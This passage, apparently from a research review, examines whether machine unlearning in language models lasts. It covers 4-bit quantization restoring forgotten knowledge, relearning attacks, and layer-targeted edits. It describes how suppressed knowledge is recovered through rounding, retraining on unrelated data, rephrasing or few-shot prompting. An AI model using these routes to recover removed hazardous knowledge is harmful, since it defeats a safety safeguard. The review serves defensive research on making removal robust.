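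| Gradient ascent, staying close to the original model | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO, with training on text to keep | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Gradient ascent alone withstood the rounding, but it had also destroyed the knowledge that the model was supposed to keep.

With N bits, the distance between neighboring levels in a group of weights is

$$\Delta=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}} .$$

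If the largest weight is 0.8, the quantization levels are 0.1 apart at 4 bits and 0.00625 apart at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.23 to 0.21. At 4 bits, both values round to 0.2, so the change disappears. At 8 bits, they round to 0.23125 and 0.2125, so most of the change survives. Zhang and colleagues argue that unlearning usually makes such small changes because developers choose low learning rates to protect the rest of the model.

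A small change can survive rounding if the weight is near a boundary. Moving from 0.251 to 0.249 changes the rounded value from 0.3 to 0.2, which is 50 times the original change. If weights are spread evenly between rounding levels a distance Δ apart, a change of δ smaller than Δ crosses a boundary with probability δ/Δ. *QUAIL* (2026) identifies changes below Δ/2 as the ones at risk, and by this calculation more than half of those weights return to their old rounded value. Weights that do cross move by a full step, so rounding preserves the average change but makes the edit coarser and noisier. The removed knowledge evidently returns anyway, but weights rounding to their old values may not be the entire reason.

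Deleting a weight is safer in this respect than weakening it. Zero is one of the levels in this scheme, so a deleted weight stays deleted, but rounding can cancel the weakening. For example, halving 0.14 gives 0.07, and both round to 0.1.

Concentrating an edit in fewer weights gives limited protection against 4-bit rounding. The steps at 4 bits are 16 times wider than at 8 bits, and making each change 16 times larger without increasing the norm would mean fitting the edit into 1/256 as many weights. It is simpler to increase the norm, as Zhang and colleagues did with a method called SURE. SURE scores modules such as attention heads by the size of their gradients on the text to forget, then trains only those above a global threshold, at a higher learning rate than usual. With NPO, the score for the novels was 0.0 both before and after 4-bit rounding. In some cases, the method severely harmed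 performance on other tasks. With one form of gradient ascent, accuracy on a test of truthfulness fell from 35.1% to 0.2%.

SURE changes both where the edit falls and how large it is, so its success doesn't show that concentrating the edit protects it against rounding. The edit's size is the better explanation, because the higher learning rate moves more weights across a rounding boundary. The threshold was meant to limit the damage that this rate would do to the rest of the model.

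In *Forgetting Only What Matters*, Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026) edit only selected layers. For each layer, they divide the gradient norm on the data to forget by the gradient norm on the data to keep. They train the layers whose ratio is above a global cutoff, and add more layers only if the model hasn't forgotten enough. The table gives memorization scores for Llama-3.2-1B, which scored 5.80 before unlearning.

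| Method | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO on the whole model | 2.06 | 3.12 | 3.68 |
| NPO with SURE | 1.60 | 2.06 | 2.42 |
| Selected layers | 1.24 | 2.04 | 2.44 |

The method with selected layers ended with a much lower score than whole-model training, but its score still roughly doubled at 4 bits, to the same level as SURE's. Two-thirds of that increase had already occurred at 8 bits, where Zhang and colleagues saw almost no recovery. Rounding can therefore still weaken an edit limited to a few layers. The methods also have different training objectives, so the lower final score may not be due to the number of layers.

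### Testing for knowledge left in the weights

Retraining a model on the facts it has unlearned is an ambiguous test, because the training may teach them again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid this by training on some of the unlearned facts and testing others that can't be inferred from them. If accuracy on the others recovers, those facts must still have been in the weights. For facts learned in the model's original training, accuracy on the tested facts recovered to 88% of its level before unlearning. Deeb and Roger warn that tests on facts added later by fine-tuning may make unlearning look more robust than it is.

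Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tested two methods and found that training on unrelated data could also restore the earlier performance almost completely. Rephrasing questions or adding five worked examples to the prompt could increase accuracy more than tenfold, which showed that the methods had failed to block the knowledge. Since the unrelated training could hardly have taught the knowledge again, the recovery after it showed that the methods had also failed to remove it.

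Steering a model at run time can't remove knowledge from its weights. In its survey of unlearning methods, *K-Bench* (2026) notes that run-time changes may suppress an answer while leaving the representation behind it intact. Anyone who can run the model without the steering has the original model again, even if the steering is spread over more layers.

### Varying where the edit falls

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing whether the placement of the edited weights affects relearning. The study edited facts about athletes and their sports in three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. It kept the number of trainable weights the same for most selections and varied where those weights were in the model.

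Guo and colleagues made two of their selections by applying a global threshold to scores based on the model's output. One used causal tracing, and the other used attribution patching, a gradient-based estimate of how replacing a part's activation would change the output. Attribution patching is therefore closely related to the first-order score. They also selected the MLP parts that seem to look up the athlete's sport. To find these parts, they trained probes to read the sport from the residual stream and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest, around layers 2 to 8.

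In one experiment, models were edited to give 16 or 64 athletes a wrong sport. Each edited model was then retrained on the true sports of half of those athletes and tested on the other half. Retraining recovered as much as 63% of the forgotten facts after edits chosen by causal tracing, but about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. After edits chosen by their effect on the output, probes could still read the original sport almost perfectly from early layers, so those edits had mostly blocked the model from using the fact rather than removing it.

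A second task was to make the model forget the sport of every basketball player. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the model still gave the true answer.

| Parts trained | Original wording | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 |
| Lookup layers | 0.2 | 11.0 |
| All MLP parts | 0.0 | 27.9 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 |

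Edits chosen by attribution patching look perfect in the original question format, but not when the format changes. Training the whole model was far more robust than training the parts chosen by either output-based method, and training the lookup layers was more robust still. Concentrated edits were both the most and the least robust, so the choice of layers explains these results better than the number of layers. The size of the change probably doesn't explain the relearning result with 64 athletes, because the learning rate for causal tracing was at least as high as for the lookup layers in all three models. However, equal learning rates don't guarantee changes of equal norm.

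The advantage over unselected edits is less certain. Guo and colleagues note that on the relearning test, training the whole model, all MLP parts or random parts was "competitive" with training the lookup layers. On a broader set of facts, no edited model relearned more than 7%, so the test could hardly distinguish them. The safest conclusion is that choosing parts by their effect on the output can be worse than not choosing at all.

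A first-order score, like attribution patching, measures effects on the output. In the experiment on broader facts, attribution patching selected parts holding 60% of the MLP weights that turn a stored fact into an answer, but only 9% of those in the lookup layers. A global threshold on similar scores might therefore put most of an edit where it only blocks the answer. A layerwise threshold that gives each layer an equal share would reach the lookup layers, though with a small part of the budget. Guo and colleagues did not test a layerwise threshold, so this is an inference.

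### A model whose facts have a known location

Researchers normally don't know which weights store a fact, but in *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained models in which they did. They split invented people into six groups and let training on each group's personal details change only that group's own random 5% of the eligible weights, which were in every layer except the last two. The task was then to remove the details of three groups, which were stored in about 15% of the eligible weights.

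Boglioni and colleagues measured how well each unlearning method's changes picked out the correct weights, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best existing method, SimNPO, scored 0.515 for email addresses in the smaller model, although it suppressed the answers well. A simple method that could change only the correct weights scored 0.915. The researchers then briefly trained the edited models on other people's details and counted how many of the 100 forgotten people's email addresses came back. The restricted method leaked the fewest, but it did no better than SimNPO for phone and driver's license numbers.

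This is evidence that choosing the right weights helps a removal last, and that a lasting edit doesn't have to be confined to a few layers. The restricted edit took roughly equal random shares of nearly every layer, as a layerwise threshold would. But its training objective also differed from SimNPO's. Applying the restricted edit's objective to a random 15% of the weights would show how much choosing the correct weights contributed. Ordinary training may not confine facts to a small set of weights. In the image network where a random mask did as well as SalUn's, there may have been no such set to find.

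### Other reasons an edit resists retraining

Whether a removal lasts can depend on the direction of the change as well as its layer. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) splits a model's internal representations into dominant directions, along which they vary most, and minor ones. Existing methods mostly change the dominant directions, and relearning reverses those changes much more easily than changes along minor directions. A method that targets minor directions resisted relearning better. Projection edits that keep only the directions with the largest singular values could have the same weakness as existing methods, although they compute those values from differences between examples, not from the representations themselves.

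The training method can also make a removal last longer, even when the edit stays in the same layers. *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025) adds sharpness-aware minimization, which trains a model so that small changes to its weights have little effect on the loss. This made all three unlearning methods tested harder to reverse. With negative preference optimization (NPO), the removal also held up better under retraining on unrelated data.

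*Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) applies a related kind of smoothing to the representations at one layer and compares different choices of layer. Middle and late layers resisted relearning better than early ones, though stronger retraining weakened the result at every layer. Guo and colleagues had the best results in early MLP layers. The two studies changed different things, so their findings don't contradict each other, but they don't establish a general rule about depth.

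Whether the removal lasts also depends on the kind of retraining. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) removes knowledge in stages (the "layers" of its title), one portion of the data at a time. The resulting models resisted retraining on multiple-choice questions but were less resistant to retraining on ordinary text. Orgad and colleagues' deletions likewise withstood harmless fine-tuning better than fine-tuning on a few harmful examples.
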